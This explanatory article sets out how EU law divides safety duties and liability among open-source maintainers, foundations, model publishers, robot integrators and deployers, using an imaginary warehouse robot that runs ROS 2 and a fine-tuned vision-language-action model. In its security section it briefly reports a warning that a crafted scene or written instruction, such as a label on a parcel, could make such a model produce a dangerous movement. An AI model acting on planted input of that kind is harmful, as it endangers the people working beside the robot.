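# Who is responsible for safety when open-source AI components are used in robots: EU rules for maintainers, robot makers and users

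## The robot, the people behind it and the laws that apply

Anyone may read, use, change and pass on open-source software. Robot makers rely on it heavily, and some have begun to work with AI models released on similar terms. Because robots can injure people, European Union law has to settle who must make sure that a robot containing other people's code is safe, and who compensates people injured by an unsafe one.

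Four EU laws divide that work. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, covers the cybersecurity of digital products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive or PLD, covers compensation. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, covers the safe design of machines. The fourth is the AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In early December 2026, most of the provisions that matter for robots had not yet taken effect.

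### A warehouse robot and its parts

The example in this section is an imaginary warehouse robot with a wheeled base and one arm. It lifts parcels from shelves and puts them on a conveyor belt, and people work in the same aisles. The firm that builds the robot buys the motors, cameras and emergency stop from ordinary suppliers and downloads most of the software from the internet for free.

The lowest layer is the Linux operating system, which shares the computer's processor and memory among programs and connects them to the hardware. ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) runs on top of Linux and, despite its name, mainly passes messages between programs. It carries images from the camera program to other programs, and commands to the motors. A motion-planning package, which a volunteer wrote and still maintains, works out how the arm's joints should turn to move the gripper from one place to another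 without hitting anything.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) determines what the robot picks up and where it puts it. This AI model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue box on the belt", into robot movements. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes how such models treat control as a prediction problem. A VLA predicts the next piece of a movement, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. An open-weight model is one whose publisher lets anyone download those numbers. The robot's builder has also fine-tuned the model, meaning it continued the training on recordings of its own robot arm, so the weights in the robot are no longer exactly the ones the publisher released.

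Real products resemble this robot to differing degrees. TurtleBot 4, a small mobile robot that Clearpath Robotics sells for research and teaching, comes with ROS 2 installed. The fine-tuned VLA is the part of the example with the least experience behind it, because VLAs have a shorter commercial history. Perlo and colleagues point to open-source resources from the robot-model developer Physical Intelligence and the robot maker Unitree. They also judged in 2025 that the newest robot models were only slowly being paired with hardware good enough to make use of them.

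### The people

The volunteer who looks after the motion-planning package is its *maintainer*, the person who decides which changes go into an open-source project. A non-profit *foundation* hosts the ROS 2 code and organises its development. Such a foundation can be an "open-source software steward" under the CRA, with lighter duties than a manufacturer. The *model publisher* is the organisation that released the VLA's weights.

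The *integrator* is the firm that builds these parts into a robot and supplies it under its own name. This firm is the "manufacturer" under the CRA, the PLD and the Machinery Regulation, even if it wrote almost none of the software. The *deployer* is the warehouse company that uses the robot under its own authority. The worker is the person whose wrist the robot's arm breaks when it swings across the aisle.

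These roles can overlap. A warehouse company that builds a robot for its own use counts as a manufacturer under both the Machinery Regulation and the PLD, even if it never sells one.

Contracts connect only some of these people. The integrator has a sales contract with the deployer, and the deployer employs the worker. The integrator and the maintainer are usually connected only by an open-source licence, which commonly disclaims all warranties. The worker has probably never heard of the maintainer or the model publisher. If only contract law applied, the maintainer and the worker would owe each other nothing, and the worker would have no claim against the integrator.

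### How a fault in free code becomes an injury

*Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines physical AI as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. The arm moves, the cameras record the new scene, and the programs compute the next movement from that recording. Small faults matter because a wrong or late value anywhere in this loop goes straight into the next command.

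Each of the four free components can introduce a hazard. If a faulty Linux driver delays a stop command by a fifth of a second, an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 30 centimetres. If ROS 2 delivers an image late, the planner computes a path around the spot where the worker stood a moment earlier. A bug in the planner's collision check can also make it skip thin objects, such as a forearm.

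The VLA can fail without a bug in the ordinary sense. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a model that misidentifies an object in view and then produces a plausible but unsafe plan around it. They also describe a "reality gap", in which models trained in simulation often behave differently in the physical world. Lighting alone can cause such a difference. The testing company Intertek notes in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that a vision system may work well under normal light but degrade under glare, dust or obstruction, which are not rare in a warehouse.

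Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. These reports concern AI control in general, so they are not evidence that a free component is more dangerous than one the integrator bought. A bought planner could have the same bug.

The way people find and repair the fault does differ. With source code, somebody can locate the faulty line and correct it, and every firm that uses the package can adopt the correction. Model weights contain no such line, so engineers who see a wrong movement respond with more training, or with limits on speed and reach imposed from outside the model. In the example, the integrator also changed the weights, so after the accident it may be hard to tell whether the dangerous movement comes from the publisher's training or the integrator's.

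### Safety and security

In this field, safety means preventing injury, while security means protecting against people who deliberately exploit a weakness. The planner that skips thin objects is a safety problem because it could hurt someone even if nobody attacked the robot. If the integrator leaves the robot's ROS 2 messages without any check on who sends them, that is a security problem. The robot works normally until someone on the warehouse network starts sending it commands, which could cause the same broken wrist.

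If a robot runs a VLA, an attacker may not need network access. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a visual scene or written instruction that the model turns into a dangerous movement. For example, a label on a parcel might trigger such a movement.

The distinction matters legally because the laws roughly follow it. A "vulnerability" under the CRA is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so the thin-object bug is not one unless an attacker could use it. The Machinery Regulation covers both problems. Faults and errors in a control system must not lead to hazardous situations, and where the risks call for it, the system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would create one. The CRA also addresses safety, since manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks partly to limit the effects of incidents on users' health and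 safety. Once the main provisions of the two laws apply, an integrator that leaves the command channel open will be responsible for it under both.

### Duty and liability

A duty here is something the law requires and authorities can enforce even if nobody has been hurt. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can demand documents from an integrator. Under the CRA, they can also impose fines or ask for fines to be imposed. Under the Machinery Regulation, they can obtain the source code in the technical file if they need it to check compliance.

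Liability is the obligation to compensate someone after they have suffered harm. If the parties do not settle, a court decides. Liability under the PLD does not depend on fault. The worker has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the integrator was careless.

The CRA and the PLD can both apply when a robot lacks a security update. Suppose that attackers get in through a known weakness that the integrator never repaired, and a worker is injured. Once the CRA applies in full, an authority can act against the integrator for neglecting the weakness, even before any accident. The worker can claim compensation only after being injured. A recital of the CRA, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, places the obligation to provide security updates in the CRA. Under the same recital, a lack of updates can trigger the manufacturer's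 liability under the PLD.

Breach of a duty also makes a claim easier to win. If the worker shows that the robot did not comply with a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court must presume that the robot was defective unless the integrator proves otherwise. Under the PLD, a product is defective if it lacks either the safety that the law requires or the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", so an integrator that met every written requirement can still lose on the second ground.

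### The four laws

Most of the duties start when a product is *placed on the market*, which means it is first supplied in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The CRA, the PLD and the Machinery Regulation define this almost identically, and all three include supply free of charge. The integrator clearly does this when it sells its robot. Whether the maintainer and the model publisher also do it when they put their work online depends on what counts as commercial activity.

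**The Cyber Resilience Act** protects users of digital products against attackers. It covers hardware and software with a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network, which includes practically every warehouse robot. It also covers components that are placed on the market separately. The Act applies mainly to manufacturers, with further duties for importers and distributors. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* reporting page. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. The requirements on design, documentation and the handling of vulnerabilities apply from 11 December 2027.

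**The Product Liability Directive** protects natural persons, so a warehouse worker has the same right to compensation as a consumer. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes. The worker can therefore claim for the injured wrist, but the deployer cannot claim for its crushed shelving. The directive replaces one from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. The robot's manufacturer is liable first, and if a defective component caused the damage, the component's manufacturer is liable as well. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Because it is a directive, each Member State must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

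Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old directive continued to cover those placed on the market before that date. A robot first supplied on 9 December itself would have come under neither. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in May 2026, closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

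**The Machinery Regulation** protects the health and safety of people near machines and, where appropriate, domestic animals, property and the environment. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers. Before a robot goes on sale, they must assess the risks, design them out where possible, and carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the robot meets its legal requirements. For some categories of machine, an independent "notified body" must take part in the assessment. Importers and distributors also have duties, and Member States may add rules to protect workers while they use machines. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Germany's statutory accident insurers say in DGUV's guidance page *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that there is no transitional phase: manufacturers apply the old Machinery Directive until 19 January and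 only the new regulation from the day after.

**The AI Act** aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while encouraging the use of trustworthy AI. It applies mainly to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own name, and to a lesser extent to deployers. Its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems. For AI in products, these requirements apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned before the July 2026 amendment. The amendment also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission is instead to set the requirements for robot makers under the Machinery Regulation, in delegated acts (binding rules it adopts under a power in a law) due to apply by the same date.

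| Law | What it protects | Main addressees | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Users of digital products, against attackers | Manufacturers; importers and distributors; stewards, more lightly | 11 September 2026 (reporting); 11 December 2027 (the rest) |
| Product Liability Directive | People whom a defective product harms | Manufacturers of products and components; importers; distributors as a fallback | Products first supplied from 9 December 2026 |
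| Machinery Regulation | People near machines | Manufacturers; importers and distributors | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Providers and deployers of AI systems | 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products; for machinery, through the Machinery Regulation |

These dates apply to each individual robot, not the model range. If the integrator first supplies a unit on 7 December 2026, it comes under the 1985 product liability rules and the old Machinery Directive. An identical unit first supplied a week later comes under the revised PLD but still under the old Machinery Directive. A third, first supplied in February 2027, comes under the new versions of both. None of the three has to meet the CRA's design requirements when it goes on sale, although the integrator must already report attacks that exploit a vulnerability in them. All three could be working in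 the same aisle in 2029, running the same version of the same volunteer's package, and the worker's lawyer would first have to find out which robot broke the worker's wrist and when the integrator first supplied it.

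## When publishing code or model weights counts as supplying a product

The integrator supplies a product whenever it sells a robot. The volunteer who put the motion planner online and the organisation that released the VLA's weights did not sell the integrator anything, and they may not know that the robot exists. Whether EU law treats them as suppliers depends on the licence they chose and on whether and how they earn money from the release.

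The articles of the CRA, the PLD and the AI Act do little to settle when publishing code or model weights counts as supplying a product. Most of the detail is in recitals, which help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own. For the CRA, the European Commission also published draft guidance in March, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), and approved the final text on 27 July. Formal adoption has to wait until all language versions exist, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. The Commission's guidance is not binding, but the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, expects it to influence national authorities (*European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, 2026). It covers only the CRA, so courts that apply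 the PLD will have to work from the directive itself.

### Three tests

Under the CRA, software is free and open-source if its source code is "openly shared" and its licence grants all the rights needed to access, use, modify and redistribute it freely. Supplying such software for free is much less likely to count as commercial, but it still can, so meeting the definition does not automatically exempt software from the law. According to recital 18 of the CRA, supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it. This also holds for components meant for other firms' products, such as the motion planner.

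Software that is free of charge but not open-source gets no such allowance. The European Commission's draft applies general EU product rules to it, under which supply is commercial if it happens in a business-related context. Authorities judge this case by case, considering, for instance, how regularly the supplier provides products and what it intends. A robot company that offers a closed-source camera driver as a free download is therefore probably supplying a product, but it probably would not be if it published the driver's source code under an open licence and earned nothing from it.

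Open-source projects often have dozens of authors, and only some of them can be suppliers. Under the final guidance, as summarized by the law firm Orrick in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), those who publish software and have primary control over its development and releases are responsible for it. An engineer who sends the planner's maintainer a correction does not become responsible for the planner.

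The PLD's shorter rule excludes open-source software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. Read literally, the "or" means the directive would never apply to a planner that a volunteer writes as a hobby and later sells, because the volunteer developed it outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 supports the opposite reading, because it brings software back under the directive when someone supplies it for a price.

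The directive has another limit that the CRA lacks. It treats software as a product, but recital 13 excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". The reasoning seems to be that software does damage only when a computer executes it. Under the CRA, it makes no difference whether code is compiled, meaning translated into instructions for a processor. In an example from the European Commission's draft, a company licenses source code to a customer who still has to adapt and compile it, and the company is responsible under the CRA for the code it delivered. According to a footnote, manufacturers cannot be liable for such code under the PLD, but may be under national tort law.

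That footnote is weak authority. The document's introduction limits its scope to the CRA, and the footnote excludes "computer code itself", which is broader than the exclusion in recital 13. The CRA defines all software as computer code, so a literal reading would cancel the PLD's rule that software is a product. The Commission presumably meant source code, but even that reading is hard to apply to the many ROS 2 packages written in Python, which computers run from the source text without the user compiling it first. If the volunteer's planner is one of them, the uploaded file is both the source code and the program that moves the arm.

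The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exemption ends if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system. It also does not cover prohibited practices (Article 5) or systems with transparency duties (Article 50), such as chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, people who charge for an AI component or otherwise monetise it should not benefit from the open-source exceptions.

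Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act does not define "open-source", which leaves the Commission some freedom in enforcing it. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) argues that the missing definition encourages "openish" systems and that the exemption is very limited. The limits matter particularly for robots, because an AI system that could injure someone may well be classed as high-risk, and the exemption does not cover high-risk systems.

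### What makes free software commercial

Software is commercial if its publisher charges for it or for some of its features. It can also be commercial if the publisher uses it to sell something else. In the European Commission's draft, a free VPN program counts as commercial because users can pay for additional servers through it. A free program for managing a fleet of robots would also count if it let users buy cloud storage from its publisher.

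Recital 15 of the CRA lists paid support as a sign of commercial activity if the price does more than cover costs. For open-source software, the Commission applies a more lenient test based on whether people have to pay to get the software itself. Under the draft guidance, the CRA does not cover a freely downloadable command-line tool whose publisher sells training in how to use it, but it does cover an operating system whose publisher sells an edition that includes technical assistance. The final guidance keeps this distinction, according to Orrick.

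Recital 103 of the AI Act is stricter because it lists technical support among the ways of monetising an AI component. Suppose the volunteer replaces the planner's collision check with a small trained model, gives it away, and sells training days to robot makers. The CRA still does not apply to the volunteer, but the volunteer can no longer count on the AI Act's open-source exceptions. Transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, do not count as monetisation, so a volunteer whose customers are all that small might keep the exceptions.

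Under all three laws, personal data can take the place of a price, unless the publisher uses it only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Publishing robot software that sends camera recordings back to the publisher could therefore count as supplying a product. If workers are recognisable in the recordings and the publisher uses them to train its next model, the exception does not apply. Under the CRA, the processing must be a condition for using the software, so optional data sharing should not count. Recital 103 of the AI Act refers only to "the use of personal data", without that condition. Recordings that contain only joint angles and motor currents would normally not be personal data.

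Donations rarely make software commercial. Recital 15 of the CRA is hard to apply because it treats donations above cost as a sign of commercial activity but exempts those accepted without the intention of making a profit. Orrick reports that, under the final guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to make a profit, even if donations exceed costs. The European Commission's draft guidance counts a developer's reasonable living expenses as legitimate. A donation becomes a price when people must donate to get the product. One example in the draft is a publisher who shares the source code with everyone but reserves ready-to-run versions and guaranteed security fixes for donors. A robot maker could hardly do without either, so its donation would be a purchase. The PLD's recital on open-source software and the AI Act's recital 103 do not mention donations, but a court could easily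 treat a compulsory donation as a price.

Under the CRA, software does not become commercial because someone paid for its development. If the integrator pays the volunteer to add support for its gripper and the volunteer publishes the feature for everyone, the planner stays outside the CRA. Regular releases and code contributions from companies do not change this. Uploading software to a public repository is not in itself commercial under any of the three laws. The draft also excludes sample code in tutorials.

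### Are model weights software?

A weights file holds only numbers, which a separate program uses to compute the robot's movements. That program is software under any definition, but it is less clear whether the numbers also count as software.

The CRA defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". According to the European Commission's draft, computer code generally means instructions that a processor executes directly or instructions in a programming language. Model weights don't fit either description. Recital 17 also refers to "software and data" that people share openly, which suggests that the legislators saw software and data as different things. On this reading, someone who publishes only a weights file supplies no software, even if they earn money from it.

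The argument for including weights is that, in a VLA, they determine almost everything about how the arm moves, and an attacker can change the arm's behaviour as effectively by tampering with them as by changing the code. A usable VLA release also normally includes the program that runs the model, so an authority could treat the package as one software product.

If weights are software, they may still not count as open source under the CRA. Its definition requires public source code, and nobody writes weights in a programming language. The nearest equivalent would be the training code, perhaps with the training data, which many publishers do not release. A company that releases only the weights could then fail the definition and lose the milder treatment in recital 18, so it would be better off if its weights were not software.

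The PLD does not define software, but recital 13 lists AI systems as an example and treats their providers as manufacturers. A VLA together with the program that runs it therefore easily counts as software. A bare weights file could be information rather than a product, like source code or an e-book. However, the directive treats digital manufacturing files, which control machines such as 3D printers to produce an object, as products. A lawyer for an injured worker could argue that weights are equivalent because they also control a machine. The publisher's lawyer could reply that legislators named manufacturing files, but not weights, because data files are otherwise not products. Once the integrator has built the weights into the robot, this dispute does not help the integrator, because the directive's definition of a component covers any item, "tangible or intangible".

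The AI Act does not settle when publishing code or model weights counts as supplying a product. Under recital 103, open-source AI components include software, data and models. However, the exemption in Article 2(12) covers AI systems, and a model is only one part of a system. An integrator that combines the weights with cameras, control software and an arm creates the system, and it cannot rely on the model publisher's open licence if the robot counts as high-risk. General-purpose models have separate exceptions, which recital 104 limits to transparency requirements.

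### Licences that restrict use

Three common types of licence for model weights are enough to test the definitions: a permissive licence that lets anyone use the model for any purpose, a licence for research or non-commercial use only, and a licence that is free until the user's business reaches a certain size.

The permissive licence passes all three tests. A licence that requires people to share modified versions on the same terms should pass too. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* reports that the Commission accepts such terms in its guidelines on general-purpose models. The guidelines disqualify licences with research-only or non-commercial clauses, or with thresholds above which a company needs an additional licence. The guidelines apply to only one part of the AI Act, but the underlying wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102*, about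 users who can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute", concerns software and data in general, so the same reading should apply to a VLA.

The CRA and the PLD both lead to the conclusion that a licence restricting use is not open source. A non-commercial licence does not provide all the rights that the CRA requires. The PLD describes open-source licences as ones that allow "anyone" to run and change the software, which a licence that excludes warehouse operators plainly does not do. A clause that restricts only users above a certain size fails too, because those users lack the freedom that everyone else has. On the same literal reading, a clause that forbids using a model near people would also fail, even though its purpose is safety.

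Under the CRA, software with an open-source licence does not count as open-source unless its source code is also openly shared. *Openly Shared*, from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the widely used Open Source Definition, describes this requirement as a deliberate addition to the usual definition. Some licences allow a company to give its modified source code only to its customers. If an integrator does that with a modified ROS 2 package, its version is not open-source under the CRA. The final guidance is somewhat more lenient than the draft because the public source can be either "upstream" or "downstream", as Orrick puts it, a change the Cybersecurity Coalition had requested.

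Publishing code or model weights under a licence that does not meet the definition of open source does not automatically make someone a manufacturer. The publisher loses the special treatment given to open source, but the usual test of commercial activity still applies. A company that releases free weights but bars their commercial use therefore has less protection than one that allows it.

A robot maker has to check more than the licence on the download page. Developers often build a VLA on an existing vision-language model, whose terms may still apply. A VLA's code can also have a permissive licence when its weights do not.

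### Four publishers

The volunteer's planner has an open licence, a donation link and no paid version, so it falls outside the CRA and the PLD. If it follows hand-written rules, it is not an AI system and the AI Act does not apply. Otherwise, the Act exempts it within the limits of Article 2(12). None of this changes if an integrator comes to depend on the planner and uses it in a thousand robots.

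A university laboratory that publishes a VLA alongside a research paper is in nearly the same position if it uses a permissive licence. A research grant does not make the release commercial under the CRA, and under recital 14 of the PLD, non-profit organisations are presumed not to supply open-source software in a business context. Universities may prefer non-commercial licences, which take the VLA outside all three definitions of open source. The laboratory would probably still fall outside the CRA and the PLD, since publishing research without payment is hard to call a business activity. That changes if the university's technology-transfer office sells commercial licences to the same weights. The free copies then look like samples of a commercial product, and because their licence is not open source, the university cannot rely on the open-source rules to have them treated separately.

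A university that gives its project sustained support could also become a steward under the CRA, but one whose laboratory uploads the weights once and then stops working on them probably would not. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked the Commission to say clearly that incidental support is not enough, but the final guidance does not do so.

The most difficult publisher is the company that gives weights away to sell robots or computing. Three examples in the European Commission's draft suggest different answers:

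- A company publishes a free code library that it also uses in its own paid products. It has not placed the library on the market. A robot maker that releases a VLA under an open licence, which anyone can run on any suitable arm, resembles this company. OSADL (2026), an organisation for open source in industry, reached a similar view before the final guidance came out: commercial activity is likely only if the company also distributes the component itself for a fee.
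- The free VPN program is on the market because people buy services through it. A VLA release that sends users to the company's paid servers for its best results looks more like this.
- A printer and the drivers on its maker's website are one product, because the printer cannot work without them. If the published weights are necessary for the company's own robot to do its job, they are part of that robot, even if customers download them separately.

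This company may fare worse under the PLD. Recital 26 gives the example of products supplied free of charge in a sponsoring campaign, which still have "an economic or business character". Free weights that advertise a robot are similar. Recital 103 of the AI Act also counts against the company, because it treats services related to the AI component as monetisation, and paid computing for running the model is such a service.

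The fourth publisher offers a free edition and a paid one. The CRA treats these as separate products, even if their code is almost identical. The company is the manufacturer of the paid edition but has only a steward's duties for the free one. If an individual publishes both, the free edition falls outside the CRA. This lighter treatment applies only if the free edition is really open-source, so a company that puts a non-commercial licence on its free weights cannot rely on it. The PLD has no rule that separates editions, and a court might well find that the free edition exists to win customers for the paid one.

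| Who publishes what | CRA | PLD | AI Act's open-source exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer: open licence, donation link | Outside | Outside | Available, within the limits of Article 2(12) |
| Volunteer: free AI component, training sold separately | Outside | Probably outside | Probably lost, except between microenterprises |
| University: VLA under a non-commercial licence, nothing sold | Not open-source, but probably outside | Not open-source, but probably outside | Probably unavailable |
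| Company: open VLA, given away to sell robots | Outside if it works independently of the company's products | Unclear, possibly inside | Unclear |
| Company: open VLA that leads users to paid computing | Probably inside | Probably inside | Probably lost |
| Company: free open-source edition beside a paid one | Outside, apart from steward duties | Unclear | Unclear |
| Company: source code licensed for a fee | Inside | Outside, in the Commission's view | Lost, if it is AI |
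| Non-profit: paid edition, income spent on its aims | Outside, apart from steward duties | Inside | Lost, if it is AI |

The AI Act column is narrower than the others, because a publisher that loses the exceptions has duties only if another part of the Act applies to what it published.

The three laws differ most clearly in how they treat non-profits. The European Commission's draft describes an organisation that earns money from search engines through its browser and spends all of it on non-profit aims, and concludes that the browser is not on the market. A robotics foundation could sell integrators a supported edition of its planner on the same basis. Under the PLD, though, non-profits lose their protection when they supply software commercially, and charging a price is enough to make the supply commercial. The foundation could therefore have to compensate a worker injured because of a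 security hole in the planner, even though it had none of a manufacturer's duties for that planner under the CRA.

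## What open-source maintainers and foundations must do

Most of the people whose code ends up in the warehouse robot have no duties under the CRA. The foundations and companies behind some projects have a few duties as open-source software stewards, all concerning security. If a foundation learns that the motion planner fails to account for forearms, but no attacker could exploit the bug, the CRA does not require it to tell anyone.

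### Who has no duties

People who only contribute code to someone else's open-source project have no duties for it under the CRA, and neither do their employers. For example, a gripper manufacturer has no duties for an open-source planner just because its engineers have fixed errors in it for years.

The volunteer who maintains the planner is responsible for it, but earns nothing from it and so is not its manufacturer. The volunteer cannot be its steward either, because only a "legal person" can be one. Mike Bursell, who co-chairs the policy group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), thinks this phrase includes individuals. OSADL's *What are "Open Source Stewards" in the scope of the CRA?* says it does not, and the wording supports OSADL. The CRA defines a manufacturer as "a natural or legal person" but leaves natural persons out of its definition of a steward. The French text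 has *personne morale*, which can only mean an organisation. If the volunteer founded an association to look after the planner, the association could be a steward.

Repositories such as GitHub are also mostly free of duties. In recital 20, the European Union states that merely hosting software does not place it on the market. Hosting is a kind of support that can make an organisation a steward, but a steward must support "specific products". The definition therefore probably covers a foundation that hosts a chosen set of projects, but not a platform that accepts anyone's code.

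### Who is a steward

Under Article 3(14), a steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that aims to give systematic and sustained support to the development of specific open-source products "intended for commercial activities", and that ensures their viability. Support includes running the platform where developers collaborate, hosting the code, and governing or steering the project.

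It is hard to say what a project with thousands of users is intended for. Nilsen (2026) asked the European Commission whether the maintainer decides. He was commenting on the Commission's draft guidance on behalf of CPANSec, a volunteer group that works on the security of the main package archive for the programming language Perl. Under Recital 19 of the CRA, a component counts as intended for commercial use if companies that build it into their own products regularly contribute code or money to it. A foundation with such backers therefore probably could not avoid steward status by calling its project a hobby.

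OSADL considers the Eclipse Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. very probable stewards. Companies can also be stewards. In a forum announcement, *EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and what it means for Ansible?*, the software company Red Hat describes itself as the steward of Ansible, a tool for configuring computers automatically. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* tells projects to notify their "LF steward's CRA contact" immediately if they learn that someone is exploiting a vulnerability.

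An organisation can be the steward of one project and have no role in another, and its status can change. According to OpenSSF, an organisation that stops giving sustained support may no longer be the steward, and should tell the project and others who depend on it. A robot can easily stay in service after a foundation has stopped supporting one of its components. If an organisation starts to sell the software, it becomes the manufacturer from then on, but not of the versions it supported earlier.

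### The steward's duties

Article 24 first requires stewards to have a written **cybersecurity policy** that an authority can verify. The policy must encourage developers to build software securely, handle vulnerabilities properly, including documenting and fixing them, and voluntarily report them to the authorities. OpenSSF summarizes this as a public policy, a process for receiving reports and a single point of contact.

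The steward's policy must foster good handling of vulnerabilities "by the developers", who may be volunteers and can ignore it. The steward does not have to fix anything itself. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) points out that the law is written as if stewards impose policies on projects. Many projects write their own policies, and the steward only coordinates and provides infrastructure. The steward must then answer to the authorities for a policy that other people control.

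Stewards must also **cooperate with market surveillance authorities** to reduce the risks their software poses. If an authority requests the policy and gives reasons, the steward must provide it in a language the authority can easily understand.

The **reporting duty** depends on what the steward does for the project. A steward must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in developing the software, and severe security incidents to the extent that they affect systems it provides for development. If an attacker breaks into a foundation's build server and slips malicious code into a release, the foundation must report the break-in. A foundation that only looks after a project's trademark and bank account would normally have nothing to report.

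Rico's *Update to the Stewards white paper* describes a similar scale with three levels, for non-technical, infrastructure and engineering support. The paper comes from the Open Regulatory Compliance (ORC) Working Group, which the Eclipse Foundation set up to help open-source projects with the CRA.

The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident response team. Manufacturers must send their final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of a correction becoming available, and their final report on an incident within a month of the 72-hour notification. The same timetable presumably applies to stewards, although Article 24 does not refer to the paragraphs that set it. Reporting could burden a small foundation. According to *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026), an article on the French free-software site LinuxFr.org, the reporting platform had no interface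 for automated reports when it opened in September 2026, and people had to type their reports into about twenty text fields.

Article 24 leaves a gap for robot makers because it requires stewards to inform users only about severe incidents on the stewards' own systems. Read literally, it requires a steward that learns of attacks through a flaw in the code to tell the authorities, but not the integrators whose robots contain that code. The steward's policy must promote sharing such information within the open-source community, and projects commonly publish security advisories anyway.

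Stewards probably have until 11 December 2027 to prepare for their duties, including reporting. Manufacturers already have to report under Article 14, but stewards have to report only because Article 24 extends parts of Article 14 to them, and Article 24 does not apply until that date.

If a steward neglects these duties, the market surveillance authority must require it to correct the failure. However, Article 64(10) exempts stewards from administrative fines for any infringement, so the authority has little leverage over an organisation that ignores it. In some cases it is also unclear which country's authority is responsible. The first version of the ORC white paper left that question open, according to the German technology news site heise.

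### Can a manufacturer also be a steward?

Many companies publish one edition of their software for free and sell another. Lawyers disagree about whether such a company can be the steward of the free edition, partly because the official language versions of Article 3(14) differ.

The English text of the CRA defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer". Read strictly, this excludes every company that makes any product covered by the CRA, and in September 2025 OSADL concluded that a steward cannot also be a manufacturer. The French text says *autre que le fabricant*, "other than the manufacturer", which Fermigier takes to mean the manufacturer of the supported software. On that reading, a robot maker could be the steward of a planner only if it does not sell that planner. All 24 language versions have the same legal force.

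The July 2026 guidance is more permissive and lets a company hold both roles for two editions of the same software. Fermigier objects that no language version of the CRA allows this and that the Commission can revise its non-binding guidance. His criticism deserves attention because he likes the outcome. In a July 2025 mailing-list message, he complained about a survey that assumed a company could not hold both roles.

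He may be too pessimistic about the French text. If the two editions are separate products, as they are according to the guidance, the manufacturer of the paid edition is not the manufacturer of the free one, and the French definition allows it to be the free edition's steward. Recital 19 also supports this reading, because it counts entities that publish open-source software "in a business context" among the stewards.

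Under the strict English reading, a company that sells any digital product could never be a steward. It would also not be the manufacturer of open-source software that it supports without monetising it, so it would have no duties for that software. Red Hat, for example, sells a commercial version of Ansible and would have no duties for the free one. A small foundation doing the same work would have all of a steward's duties. A court would probably try to avoid this odd result.

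The greater risk for such a company is that a court rejects the guidance and decides that the free edition is on the market too. The company would then have a manufacturer's full duties for both editions, and authorities could fine it for neglecting them.

### Security attestations

Under Article 25, the Commission may set up voluntary programmes for assessing open-source software against some or all of the CRA's security requirements. Developers, users and third parties could carry out the assessments. An attestation would record the result, for instance that the planner rejects malformed messages and that its maintainers have a working process for fixing vulnerabilities.

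Robot makers must check the components they use, and an attestation could save them some of that work. It could also spare a volunteer maintainer from answering the same questionnaire from forty companies. Giacomoni (2026), in *ORC's Joint Statement*, compares the effect of these duplicate requests on maintainers to a "denial-of-service attack", which floods a server with more requests than it can answer.

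No such attestation programme exists yet. According to the joint statement, details of a possible delegated act were not available in April 2026, and Fermigier found no mechanism in place in September. The Eclipse Foundation has started a project, *Cyber Resilience Attestations*, to draft recommendations on what attestations should contain and how to authenticate them.

Under Recital 21, robot makers, other users or public administrations could start or finance an attestation, so the maintainer would not have to. The ORC statement proposes free basic attestations and higher levels for projects that want them. Manufacturers would fund the projects directly. Nilsen's group is considering a non-profit cooperative owned by the maintainers that would sell attestations and pass the income on to the projects it supports.

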